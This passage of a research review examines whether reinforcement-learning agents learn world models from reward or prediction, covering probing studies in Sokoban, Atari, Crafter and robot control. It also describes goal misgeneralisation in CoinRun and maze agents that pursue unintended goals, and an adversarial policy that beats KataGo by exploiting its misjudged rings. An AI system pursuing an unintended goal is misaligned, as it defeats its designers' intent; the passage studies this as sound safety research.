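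Mini PacMan is a better test of whether the result depends on Sokoban's rules. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, so the situation changes even when the agent does nothing. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on this game for 250 million transitions, and at first found little evidence that it represented its steps the way the Sokoban agent had. After trying other possibilities, they found that probes could read which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The probes' scores were relatively low, and they suspect that the agent plans towards some nearby goal, such as a pill, rather than over a fixed number of steps.

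This is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban results. Bush and colleagues chose the 16-step window after the first probe had failed, and for this game they report only probes, not interventions. The probes also don't show whether the agent represents where the ghosts will go, which is the part of the game's dynamics that Sokoban lacks. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

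### Forecasting what an agent will do

If an agent stores its plan, an observer with access to its internal activity should predict its actions better than one without it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this in Sokoban with four agents. Two of them, MuZero and the newer Thinker, plan with an explicit learned model. The other two were DRC and IMPALA, a model-free agent that shows no signs of planning. For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five actions from the current board and action, with or without the agent's internal activity. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

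Access to MuZero's simulated futures raised forecasting accuracy from 40% to 87%. DRC's internal activity gave only a moderate improvement, as did IMPALA's. This similarity weakens any claim that the forecasts worked by reading DRC's plan. As Chung and colleagues point out, the activity might just be a more convenient description of the current board. But the test may have underestimated DRC. Its DRC agent was trained on only 25 million transitions, a tenth as many as the agent that Bush and colleagues studied. The forecasting network also had to learn to find the plan from at most 50,000 examples, without being told which channels to read or that each one is a map.

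Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tested whether a network could forecast if the agent would stand on it within five steps. Internal activity from DRC and IMPALA didn't improve these forecasts, and the researchers suggest that the agents ignored the blue square because it didn't affect reward. That would fit the theory of what reward requires an agent to represent, but it can't be the whole explanation. The forecasting network also received the board, including the blue square, so a readable plan of the agent's steps should still have helped. MuZero and Thinker had an advantage because the researchers had trained their models to reproduce every feature of the board, including the blue square.

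Researchers can also forecast an agent's actions by running it inside a separately trained simulator. With an accurate simulator, this method predicted the actions of DRC and IMPALA even better than the explicit plans predicted those of MuZero and Thinker. When the researchers made the learned models less accurate, the simulation forecasts generally worsened more than the plan-based ones, because the simulated agent encountered boards unlike any in its training and stopped behaving as it would in the real game.

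## Experiments that compare reward and prediction directly

The Sokoban agents learned to represent future pushes from reward alone, but those studies didn't train a copy of the network on prediction for comparison. Other researchers have come closer to this. Most kept the input and the main network the same and changed the training signal. One group kept reward as the only signal and changed how much the agent needed to predict.

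### What Atari networks encode

An Atari game stores its whole state in 128 bytes of memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used the source code of 22 games to find the bytes that hold a total of 308 facts, such as the score, the clock, and the positions of the player and the enemies. They could then measure how well linear probes recover these facts from a network that sees only the screen.

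They trained a convolutional network, the usual architecture for images, in several ways. Most were self-supervised, with training targets taken from the frames themselves and no rewards or labels. In an appendix, they also probed the same network after 50 million frames of reward training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method. Each network summarised a frame in 256 numbers. The scores below all come from frames of a trained PPO agent's play.

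| What the network learned from | Mean F1 score of the probes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess the most common value) | 0.11 |
| Reward (PPO) | 0.27 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.38 |
| Reconstructing the current frame | 0.38 |
| Predicting the pixels of the next frame | 0.54 |
| Recognising later moments (CPC) | 0.56 |
| Recognising the next frame, patch by patch (ST-DIM) | 0.62 |
| The correct labels | 0.78 |

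The facts were harder to read from the reward-trained PPO network than from a network with random weights. The PPO network scored lower in 20 of the 22 games, tied in Asteroids and did better only in Tennis (0.66 against 0.25). In four games the agent never learned to score, so it had almost no reward to learn from, but leaving those games out only narrows the gap, to 0.29 for PPO against 0.35 for random weights. Lack of experience doesn't explain the result either, because the PPO agent trained on 50 million frames, while the predictive networks trained for 80,000 steps, or at most about 5 million examples.

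In Pong, the PPO agent got the maximum score of 21, yet its probes scored 0.09, compared with 0.10 for random weights and 0.79 for ST-DIM. An agent can't play Pong that well without information about the ball, so the low probe score doesn't mean the network lacked it. The probes had to predict the exact value of each byte, out of 256 possibilities, so a network that encoded only whether the ball would pass above or below the paddle would get almost no credit. The probes also read the 256 numbers that fed directly into the agent's policy and critic. In AlphaZero, probes for some concepts worked well in early layers and much less well in later ones, and the same could be true here. The safest conclusion is that reward training made much less of the state available to a linear readout at that layer. Anand and colleagues call their results for PPO preliminary.

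The predictive networks also differed from one another. CPC (contrastive predictive coding) trains a network to pick out the true later moment from a set of wrong ones, and in Boxing a network can do this using only the on-screen clock. Probes on the CPC network scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.04 to 0.19 for the boxers' positions. Probes on the pixel predictor scored 0.27 for the clock and 0.42 to 0.54 for the positions, because the boxers cover far more pixels than the clock. In later work on probing such networks, *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) found that the quality of the representation also depended on the size of the image network and on whether training included a forward model, which predicts what comes next.

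The choice of frames also affects the score. With the same method, random weights scored 0.44 on frames from random play and 0.38 on frames from the PPO agent's play. Comparing a reward-trained network on one set of frames with a predictor on another could therefore produce a difference that training did not cause.

### Questions about a room

Atari probes mostly test what an agent represents about the current screen. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) tested what agents remember about a room after walking around it. The L-shaped room contained randomly chosen objects, with 50 possible kinds and 10 possible colours. An agent saw a small first-person image and earned 1 point for its first visit to each object. Once it had visited them all, it could earn the points again.

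Every agent had a recurrent memory, an LSTM with two layers of 256 units, and learned to explore from this reward. One was trained on the reward alone. Two others also had an auxiliary prediction loss. For this loss, an extra network started from the agent's memory and received the agent's next actions, up to 16 steps ahead. With CPC|A, a version of CPC that uses the agent's actions, the network had to distinguish the true future frame from frames of other episodes. With SimCore, it had to generate the future frame in pixels.

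A separate decoder then learned to answer questions such as "What shape is the green object?" in one word, using the agent's memory at the end of an episode. Training the decoder could not alter the agent. To measure chance performance, Das and colleagues used an agent with a blank camera image, so the decoder could learn only which answers were common. They also trained an agent directly on the questions to see how well the same architecture could do. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with margins of 1 to 6 points.

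| Question | Blank image (chance) | Reward only | Reward and CPC\|A | Reward and SimCore | Trained on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the object of a given colour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of a given object | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Whether a given object is present | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Number of objects of a given shape | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| Number of objects of a given colour | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
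| Whether two counts are equal (two question types) | 49, 70 | 53, 70 | 50, 70 | 56, 73 | 51, 76 |
| Shape of an object near another | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| Colour of an object near another | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All questions | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The reward-only agent's memory was no better than a blank image for questions about shape and colour. More powerful decoders improved the answers from SimCore's memory, up to a point, but never beat chance on the shape question when using the reward-only memory. The researchers kept the same settings in a second environment and found the same ranking.

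Every agent with a working camera visited all the objects more than once per episode, and all of these agents had the same size of memory, so neither exposure nor memory size explains the difference. But the agents with prediction losses also learned from reward, so the experiment compares reward with reward plus prediction. It also shows that adding a prediction loss is not enough, because Das and colleagues tried several versions of CPC|A, including one in which the wrong frames came from the same episode, and none did better than chance on the shape question. CPC|A did improve the memory in another way, since a decoder could reconstruct a top-down view of the room from it more accurately than from the reward-only memory.

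The questions also put the reward-only agent at a disadvantage. A red chair and a blue bathtub were worth one point each, so the agent needed to recognise objects and remember which ones it had visited, but not their colours or shapes. Under the theory of sufficient summaries, the agent can forget these details. Questions about where the objects stood or which ones the agent had visited would have better tested whether reward produces a map.

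The reward-only agent did beat chance by 10 to 14 points at counting. This may be because each agent received its previous reward as an input, so it could have tracked the number of objects by counting points. A room with more objects usually has more red ones, so the decoder could then have made a better guess even if the agent hadn't encoded any colours.

### Wear and dirt in a jet engine

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) tests both halves of the theory, what training on reward discards and what training on prediction discards. It introduces TurboSens, a simulator of a turbofan jet engine in which an agent decides on maintenance. The engine's hidden state consists of wear, which builds up slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that hides the wear until the agent cleans the engine.

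Suppose wear has raised the exhaust temperature by 6 degrees and fouling by another 4. The sensor shows a rise of 10 degrees, just as it would with 2 degrees from wear and 8 from fouling. Cleaning removes the fouling, so a reading taken straight afterwards shows the effect of wear alone, and an agent could use it to separate the two. This is harder in real engines. In *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation*, Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues (2026) call estimating engine health an ill-posed inverse problem, meaning that the measurements may not determine a single stable answer.

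The TurboSens study compared two encoders, one trained on reward with PPO and the other trained as a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which predicts its own encoding of missing or later data instead of the raw data. Because the simulator exposes the true state, the researchers could probe both encoders for wear and fouling. The PPO encoder tracked the fouling, which the policy must react to, and discarded the underlying wear. The JEPA encoder recovered wear better but ignored fouling.

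The PPO result is expected if the agent can decide when to clean from fouling alone. The JEPA result is more surprising, because people often assume that prediction captures more of the environment than reward does. A possible explanation is that a JEPA's prediction target is itself partly learned, so training can make prediction easier by dropping whatever is hard to predict. Wear changes slowly, but fouling drops abruptly when the agent cleans the engine, which a predictor can't anticipate without the agent's actions as input. If this is right, supplying the actions or training the network to predict the raw sensor readings should restore fouling to its representation.

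The researchers then combined the two signals by training the encoder as a JEPA, freezing it, and training a policy on top of it with PPO. This matched PPO training of the whole network on the simulator's default reward, and the encoder preserved more information about wear. The same frozen encoder could also be used for other tasks, with a separate policy for each.

These findings seem to conflict, because a policy that has to react to fouling should do worse when it relies on a frozen encoder that ignores fouling. The encoder may keep enough information about fouling for good decisions, but in a form that the probes read poorly. Or the policy may be able to earn the default reward with only a rough estimate of fouling. Altering the encoded fouling and observing the maintenance decisions would help distinguish these explanations.

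The result for wear also depends on the reward. An agent penalized heavily for running a badly worn engine would have a reason to track wear, and PPO might then keep that information. The experiment is therefore evidence about which parts of the state a given reward makes useful, but it doesn't show that reward-trained agents can't represent slow, hidden variables.

### Balls in a robot hand

Miller, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, made a similar comparison with a simulated robot hand that couldn't see. Its input was the last four readings from its joints and from 17 sensors that report only whether something is touching them. In one task, the hand had to bounce a ball, and in another, called Baoding, it had to rotate two balls around each other in its palm.

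All the agents used PPO and had the same encoder. Some also had an auxiliary loss for a task such as reconstructing the touch readings or predicting the encoder's own output several steps ahead, given the agent's actions. The researchers discarded the extra networks used for these tasks after training, so the finished agents were the same size. They tuned the settings separately for each method and ran each method five times.

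The agents' encodings were compared by estimating the mutual information between the encoder's output and the true state of the balls. In Baoding, the estimate for the agent that predicted its own encoding was nearly three times that for the agent trained on reward alone. The self-predicting agent was also the only one whose encoding carried detectable information about individual ball coordinates. A version of it that also learned to predict from older experience averaged 17 rotations in 10 seconds, compared with 5 for the agent trained on reward alone.

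In the bouncing task, the order was reversed, and the reward-only agent had the highest mutual information. Miller and colleagues attribute this to the agent having learned to trap the ball in a highly repetitive motion. When a hand and a ball repeat the same short cycle together, the joint angles alone are enough to estimate roughly where the ball is. An encoder that only passed on the joint angles would therefore appear to represent the ball.

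The same problem affects the Baoding result, though less obviously. Each agent was measured on its own behaviour, and an agent that soon loses control of the balls produces different data from one that keeps them turning. So even if better prediction improved play, better play may also have raised the measured information. Running every encoder on the same recorded situations would separate these effects, much as Lambrechts and colleagues tested their agents' memories on histories produced by other policies.

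Agents could also score well in the bouncing task without tracking the ball. An agent without touch sensors earned high rewards by holding its hand flat and repeating the same bouncing motion regardless of what the ball did. The agents trained to reconstruct their touch readings earned more than the reward-only agent, yet the estimated information about the ball in their state representations was zero. An auxiliary loss can therefore improve performance without improving the state representation, at least as measured by this method.

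### Prediction alone can support a policy

In the room and robot-hand experiments, the agents with prediction losses learned from reward and prediction together. Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*. They trained the part of the network that encodes the state only on prediction, and used reward only to train the policy and the critic.

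The predictions were deliberately arbitrary. A network with random weights turned each observation into a few numbers, and the agent had to predict how much those numbers would change if it took certain actions, such as moving left and then firing. Each prediction covered either a single step or a longer sequence of actions. In Atari games and in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, agents with this encoder outperformed a standard actor-critic agent whose whole network learned from reward.

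This is evidence against the idea that reward-trained agents score poorly on probes because the facts a predictor encodes are mostly useless for acting. Random predictions preserved enough information for good play here, although a predictor can discard information that the policy needs, as the arrow and wallpaper example showed. In smaller experiments, Zheng and colleagues also found that predicting further ahead helped, as did making the predictions depend on actions.

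The experiment mainly measured the agents' performance, so it doesn't show whether the encoder contained more of the game state than one trained on reward. Reward also still influenced the encoder indirectly, because as the policy improved, it led the agent into new situations that became the encoder's training data. An encoder trained to make the same predictions from random play might have been less useful.

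### When reward makes prediction worthwhile

The experiments above train agents on a prediction loss, either alongside reward or in place of it. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) tested whether reward alone would produce a predictor if the agent often couldn't see. At each step, the agent received the real observation with probability p. Otherwise it received a substitute, which a second network generated from the previous observation (real or generated) and the agent's action. The policy received no signal indicating which observations were real.

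Training adjusted both networks only to increase reward, by trying many slightly different sets of weights and moving towards those that earned more. It never compared the substitutes with the observations they replaced, so if the second network came to predict the next observation, it did so because this helped the agent.

A pole balanced on a cart shows how inaccurate such a predictor can be. When the pole is nearly upright, it falls faster the further it leans, at a rate that depends on its length. If the rate is 10 per unit of lean for the real pole and 4 in the model, a controller that pushes back with a strength of 15 per unit of lean, plus some damping, will steady both poles, while one with a strength of 5 will steady only the modeled pole. Freeman and colleagues show that a controller found to work in a randomly chosen model of the pole will often work on the real pole too. As with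 value equivalence, the model can be inaccurate as long as it leads to good actions.

In a harder task, the pole starts out hanging down and the agent has to swing it up before balancing it. The agent could still do this when it saw only 10% of the real observations, and it succeeded about half the time with 5%. To find out what the second network had learned, the researchers trained a new policy entirely on its output and then tested that policy on the real task. This worked best with networks from agents that had seen roughly 3% to 5% of the observations. The new policies could swing the pole up but balance it only briefly. When the original agents had seen most of the observations, the second network was generally useless as a simulator, because those agents had never needed one.

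The networks learned the part of the dynamics that the agents most needed for the task. Swinging the pole up takes a coordinated series of pushes, so errors in predicting its motion hurt performance. Once the pole is upright, an occasional real observation is enough to correct the agent, so accurate predictions matter less. In one network's predictions, the pole came to rest at a slight angle.

In this experiment, the researchers also trained a network of the same size to predict the next observation, using data from an agent that was learning the task. Some of the reward-trained networks were better than this predictor as simulators for training a new policy. This fits the argument by Grimm and colleagues that a small model does better if it uses its capacity for what affects value. The advantage disappeared when the predictor was ten times wider, so it depended on the predictor being small.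 The two kinds of network also learned from different experience, and the paper gives the size of the reward-trained network as 120 units in one place and 30 in another, so the comparison is less closely matched than it first appears.

In a second task, the agent moved around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding fires, and saw only the 5×5 area around it. The next view is mostly the current one, shifted. If the agent steps right, everything in view moves one square left. One typical network learned this shift reliably for steps down or right, but not for steps up or left. Its predictions were good enough for the agent to do well, but a complete transition model would cover all four directions.

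The third task was the car-racing game that Ha and Schmidhuber had used. The agent still drove well when it missed 70% of the frames. The second network predicted small changes in the car's position on the road and often anticipated bends, but it tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in sight. The researchers then trained a linear policy that received only the network's hidden activity. On average, this policy performed best when the original agent had seen about 40% of the frames. The agent had less need to predict when it saw more frames, and it lost track of the road when it saw far fewer.

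These results support the conjecture, drawn from work on blind navigation agents, that reward training produces internal structure when an agent has no easier way to succeed at its task. They are stronger evidence than a comparison of blind and sighted agents because the researchers changed how often the agent could see without changing the task. They also concern transition models, whereas the Atari and question-answering studies tested only state representations.

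However, the design made a transition model easier to learn than it would be for an ordinary agent. The second network was a separate component that received the action and had to produce output in the same format as an observation. The agent's policy was also usually too small to decode a more obscure output. This kind of help mattered in the grid task. A convolutional network, which applies the same rule at every square, learned recognisable shifts with 1,201 weights. A fully connected network with 10,650 weights could have represented the shifts more accurately, but the mappings it learned were impossible to interpret. Agents that used it did somewhat worse, though in some cases nearly as well, so a policy can sometimes work with a substitute that looks nothing like the next observation.

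## Tests that alter the environment to find shortcuts

If every training level of a game has a coin against the wall at the far right, a probe for the coin's position could be perfectly accurate on those levels even if the agent encodes only the wall, because the coin's position can be inferred from the wall's. Moving the coin away from the wall removes this correlation. If the agent then runs past the coin to the wall, the coin's position had little effect on where the agent was going.

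Tests like this check whether an agent's rule still works when things that usually occur together are separated, and they don't require access to the network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues tested sequence predictors in a similar way by forcing detours on the taxi networks.

An agent can fail for different reasons, however. It may have a wrong model of the world, such as one in which reaching the wall earns the reward. Or it may represent the level correctly and head for the wall anyway, because nothing in training favoured the coin over the wall. In that case, the agent uses a correct model to pursue a goal that the designers didn't intend. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the agent encodes or predicts in the altered world, as well as what it does there.

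### Editing single features of a Crafter world

A critic's output is a prediction, so researchers can test it directly. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) tests the critic of a model-free agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent sees only its surroundings, its inventory and its levels of health, food, water and energy, and it has no memory. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond.

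The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 10 billion steps and froze it. They then changed single features of a situation and checked whether the critic's values ranked the results as the game's rules imply. For the diamond, they took states from just before the agent first mined one and made four versions of each, one for each combination of having or lacking the diamond and the iron pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest value.

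| What the critic should value most | States tested | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond and an iron pickaxe together | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron and a stone pickaxe together | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| A ripe plant over an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Visible water, when both health and water level are low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| A visible cow, when both health and food level are low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

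Random rankings would pass the diamond and iron tests 25% of the time and the plant test 50% of the time. A critic could also pass the first two without having learned that the pickaxe makes the diamond or iron collectable. A critic that added 0.5 for a visible diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe would score the four versions 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so the right one would always come first.

This explanation requires the pickaxe to raise the value by itself, but the critic generally gives a lower estimate when the inventory is fuller. Naderi and colleagues took an early and a late observation from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of pairs, the critic's estimate for both observations was lower with the late inventory than with the early one. The agent can't see a list of its achievements, but a pickaxe in its inventory shows that it has already earned the point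 for making one. The inventory therefore indicates how much reward remains, though imperfectly, because an agent that has just used up its materials may look as if it has more left to earn than it does.

The water and food tests are better evidence that the critic combines features, because they compare differences in value. The researchers measured how much visible water added to the critic's value estimate, and checked whether it added most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. A critic that gave water a fixed bonus would fail this test.

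### Preconditions of reward or a transition model?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model. They argue that a critic that had learned only correlations would value a diamond whether or not the agent could mine it. But the combination of a diamond and a pickaxe can also correlate with reward, so the critic may have learned only a more specific correlation. The tests show that the critic has learned some preconditions of reward. A transition model would also encode that mining with a pickaxe moves the diamond from the map to the inventory, and that mining without one changes nothing.

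The diamond, iron and plant states were all one action away from a reward, so the critic could rank them without looking ahead. States that the researchers left out of the iron test would be more informative. In 3,281 of them, the agent was carrying enough material to make another stone pickaxe. If a crafting table is nearby, losing the pickaxe should matter less in these states, and losing both the pickaxe and an ingredient should matter more than losing the pickaxe alone. Correct rankings would suggest that the critic links several steps together, especially for combinations that never came up in training. Correct rankings of familiar combinations could still come from ordinary value learning, which passes estimates back from each situation to the one before it without predicting what the next situation will look like.

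The agent also died by walking into lava in 69.0% of the 10,000 evaluation episodes, which its designers hadn't intended. Lava ends the episode without any negative reward, whereas a starving agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health it loses, or up to 0.9 if it starts with the maximum of 9 points. Just before entering the lava, the agent was nearly out of food, water or energy in 99.2% of cases, and the critic predicted negative future reward in 71.84%. When the researchers trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, it stopped walking into lava and did better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant.

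The agent seems to have used correct knowledge about lava to pursue an unintended goal. The fault was in the reward, because the agent lost less of it by dying quickly than by dying slowly. Some of the deaths may still have been accidents, which a penalty would also teach the agent to avoid. Comparing how often supplies ran this low at other times would help show whether the deaths were deliberate.

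### Running past the coin

In the lava case, the agent did what its reward favoured, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, the kind of game described at the start of this section. Their agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

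They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent remains capable in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. To define it precisely, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. One probability, p(path | agent), is an average over possible goals of how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the path. The other, p(path | device), is an average over policies that have no goal. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and

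p(path | agent) > p(path | device)

In a small grid world, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

This definition concerns behaviour, so an agent can meet it without a world model. Langosco and colleagues say capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics. But an agent could cross gaps competently by following a rule such as "jump when there is a gap ahead", without encoding where the jump will take it.

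They also tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its reward estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic is wrong about the world because it predicts reward at the wall whether or not the coin is there.

The policy had apparently learned yet another rule, "move right", while the critic's rule was closer to "reach the wall". When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. This difference between the policy and the critic is also a reason for caution about the Crafter results, since the expected orderings test only the critic.

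The CoinRun failure depends heavily on the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The reward and the type of network can therefore produce a coin-seeking agent, as long as the training levels separate the coin from the wall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes the more general remedy of minimising the agent's largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent earns and the most it could have earned.

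In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, one agent showed both kinds of failure. It earned reward for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still pursued the unintended goal of collecting all the keys, going out of its way to do so before opening the last chest. Occasionally, it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display at the corner of the screen. It seems to have represented the state wrongly, treating pictures of keys it already held as keys in the maze.

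### A network that locates the cheese and may walk past it

An agent that walks past its intended goal might not represent the goal's position at all. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined this in one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the agent had to choose at some point between going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

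Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the square where the paths split. This improved the prediction even after Mini and colleagues accounted for walking distance, so cheese just behind a wall seems to attract the agent more than cheese that is an equally long walk away but further away on the screen. An agent that chose its goal by comparing route lengths wouldn't have this preference.

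About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese, including in places where it had never been during training. This is to be expected, because the cheese is visible and a convolutional network applies the same detector everywhere. The interventions are more informative. When the researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

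Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, though not to every location. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

Together, these results suggest that the network usually still encodes the cheese's position when the agent walks past it. The network uses that position, but it also tends to go to the top-right corner, and which tendency prevails depends on the maze. A behavioural test alone would have revealed the failure but not that the network had located the cheese, while a probe for the cheese would have succeeded without revealing the unintended goal.

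### Go programs that misjudge rings

Superhuman Go programs misjudge large groups of stones that connect back to themselves in a ring, which is clearly a mistake about the world. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe.

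In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. KataGo was still playing to win, but it misjudged who was winning. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often fell only one move before it lost a ring of its stones.

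KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested an explanation in a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*. To judge a group, the network may do something like walk along it in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until the group ends. If the group forms a ring, the walk never ends, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly. A ring with 4 liberties would seem to have 8 after two laps and 12 after three, although the opponent has to fill only 4. Wu estimates that such a rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so the network has little pressure to learn a better one.

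Probes on ordinary games might well miss this. McGrath and colleagues used human games to find readable chess concepts in AlphaZero, but a rule that fails in one position in a thousand would barely affect a probe's score. Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo by comparing its activity on a position containing a ring with its activity on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, and retraining KataGo on rings changed its activity there in a similar way. This links those channels to the failure, but it doesn't show that the network uses the counting rule.

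More search helped KataGo only gradually. Even with 10 million simulations per move, it lost 72% of 50 games. Its search follows the true rules but uses the network to evaluate moves and positions. A perfect transition model can therefore lead to bad decisions if the evaluation is wrong.

Like AlphaZero, KataGo isn't trained purely on reward, and it has auxiliary losses for predicting the opponent's next move and which player owns each point on the board. Those targets didn't prevent the failure, presumably because they come from the same games, in which rings are rare.

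### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. A later version won all 50 of its test games against the original opponent, but lost to a retrained one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer versions and two other repairs. One alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often each program lost to an opponent trained or retrained to beat it using rings.

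| Program | Simulations per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

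The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. The rows don't measure progress exactly, because the opponents differed and some had more training than others. But the repaired programs generally defended well against the attacks they had trained on, and lost to variations that humans find no harder to handle. This suggests that they learned to deal with particular rings but not the general rule for counting liberties.

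Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, since a program that plays only against itself may stop exploring. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on 1 million human games, without self-play. In 24 recorded games with rings, the attack succeeded with a probability of 70.44% against an ordinary convolutional network and 23.91% against one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This is evidence that self-play can't be the whole cause, although these networks were much smaller than KataGo's. The mixed design seems to help, but Ju and colleagues tested it on existing games, and the earlier repairs had also worked until researchers trained a new opponent.

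Tseng and colleagues also found an error in how KataGo handles the rules. Go forbids some moves that would repeat an earlier position, and KataGo's input includes information about this rule. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that the network's predictions don't change with the version of the rule, even in the rare positions where the version decides the game. This is a gap in what the network has learned about transitions. Search corrects this error more easily than the misjudged rings, because the consequences appear within two or three moves.

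### When an agent's habits hide a variable

Rings are rare in KataGo's training partly because its style of play seldom produces them. An agent's behaviour can also make part of the state seem redundant even in a very simple world. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek named this effect *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* (2023), and Suau illustrates it in *Breaking Habits* (2025) with a task called Key2Door.

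The agent moves left or right along a corridor with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6. A key is at position 0 and a door is at position 6. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key. Reaching the door earns 1 point with the key and nothing without it, and every step subtracts 0.01 points. In training the agent always starts at position 2, so a skilled agent goes left for the key and then right to the door. Whenever it is at position 3 or beyond, it already has the key, so it can ignore the part of its observation that shows whether it does. But if it starts at position 6 without the key, it tries to open the door when it should go back for the key.

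The agent could have a wrong model, in which being near the door implies having the key, or a correct model but an unintended goal of reaching the door. It would act the same way in both cases. A critic could help distinguish them, because an estimate close to 1 when the agent lacks the key would indicate a wrong model, and a much lower estimate would suggest the problem lies in the policy.

Suau shows that the training rule affects whether this habit forms. In place of the return, many policy-gradient methods use the *advantage*, which subtracts the value of the situation:

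A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the network's summary of the state, z, contains only the agent's position. V is then an average over visits with and without the key. The table shows the effect of moving right at position 6 for an agent that moves at random and for one that chooses the best action 90% of the time.

| | Random agent | Skilled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of having the key there | 83.2% | 99.9% |
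| Return with the key | 1 | 1 |
| Return without the key | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage with the key | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Advantage without the key | −0.695 | −0.994 |

If training uses the return, every success with the key reinforces moving right at full strength, and a failure without the key has no effect. If it uses the advantage, the skilled agent's routine successes hardly change the network, while a rare failure changes it about 166 times as much. Suau proves that in general

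A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | z)) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where P(s, a | z) is how often this state and action occur among all those with the same summary, and Q̃ is the average return of the others. The more routine a case is, the smaller its weight.

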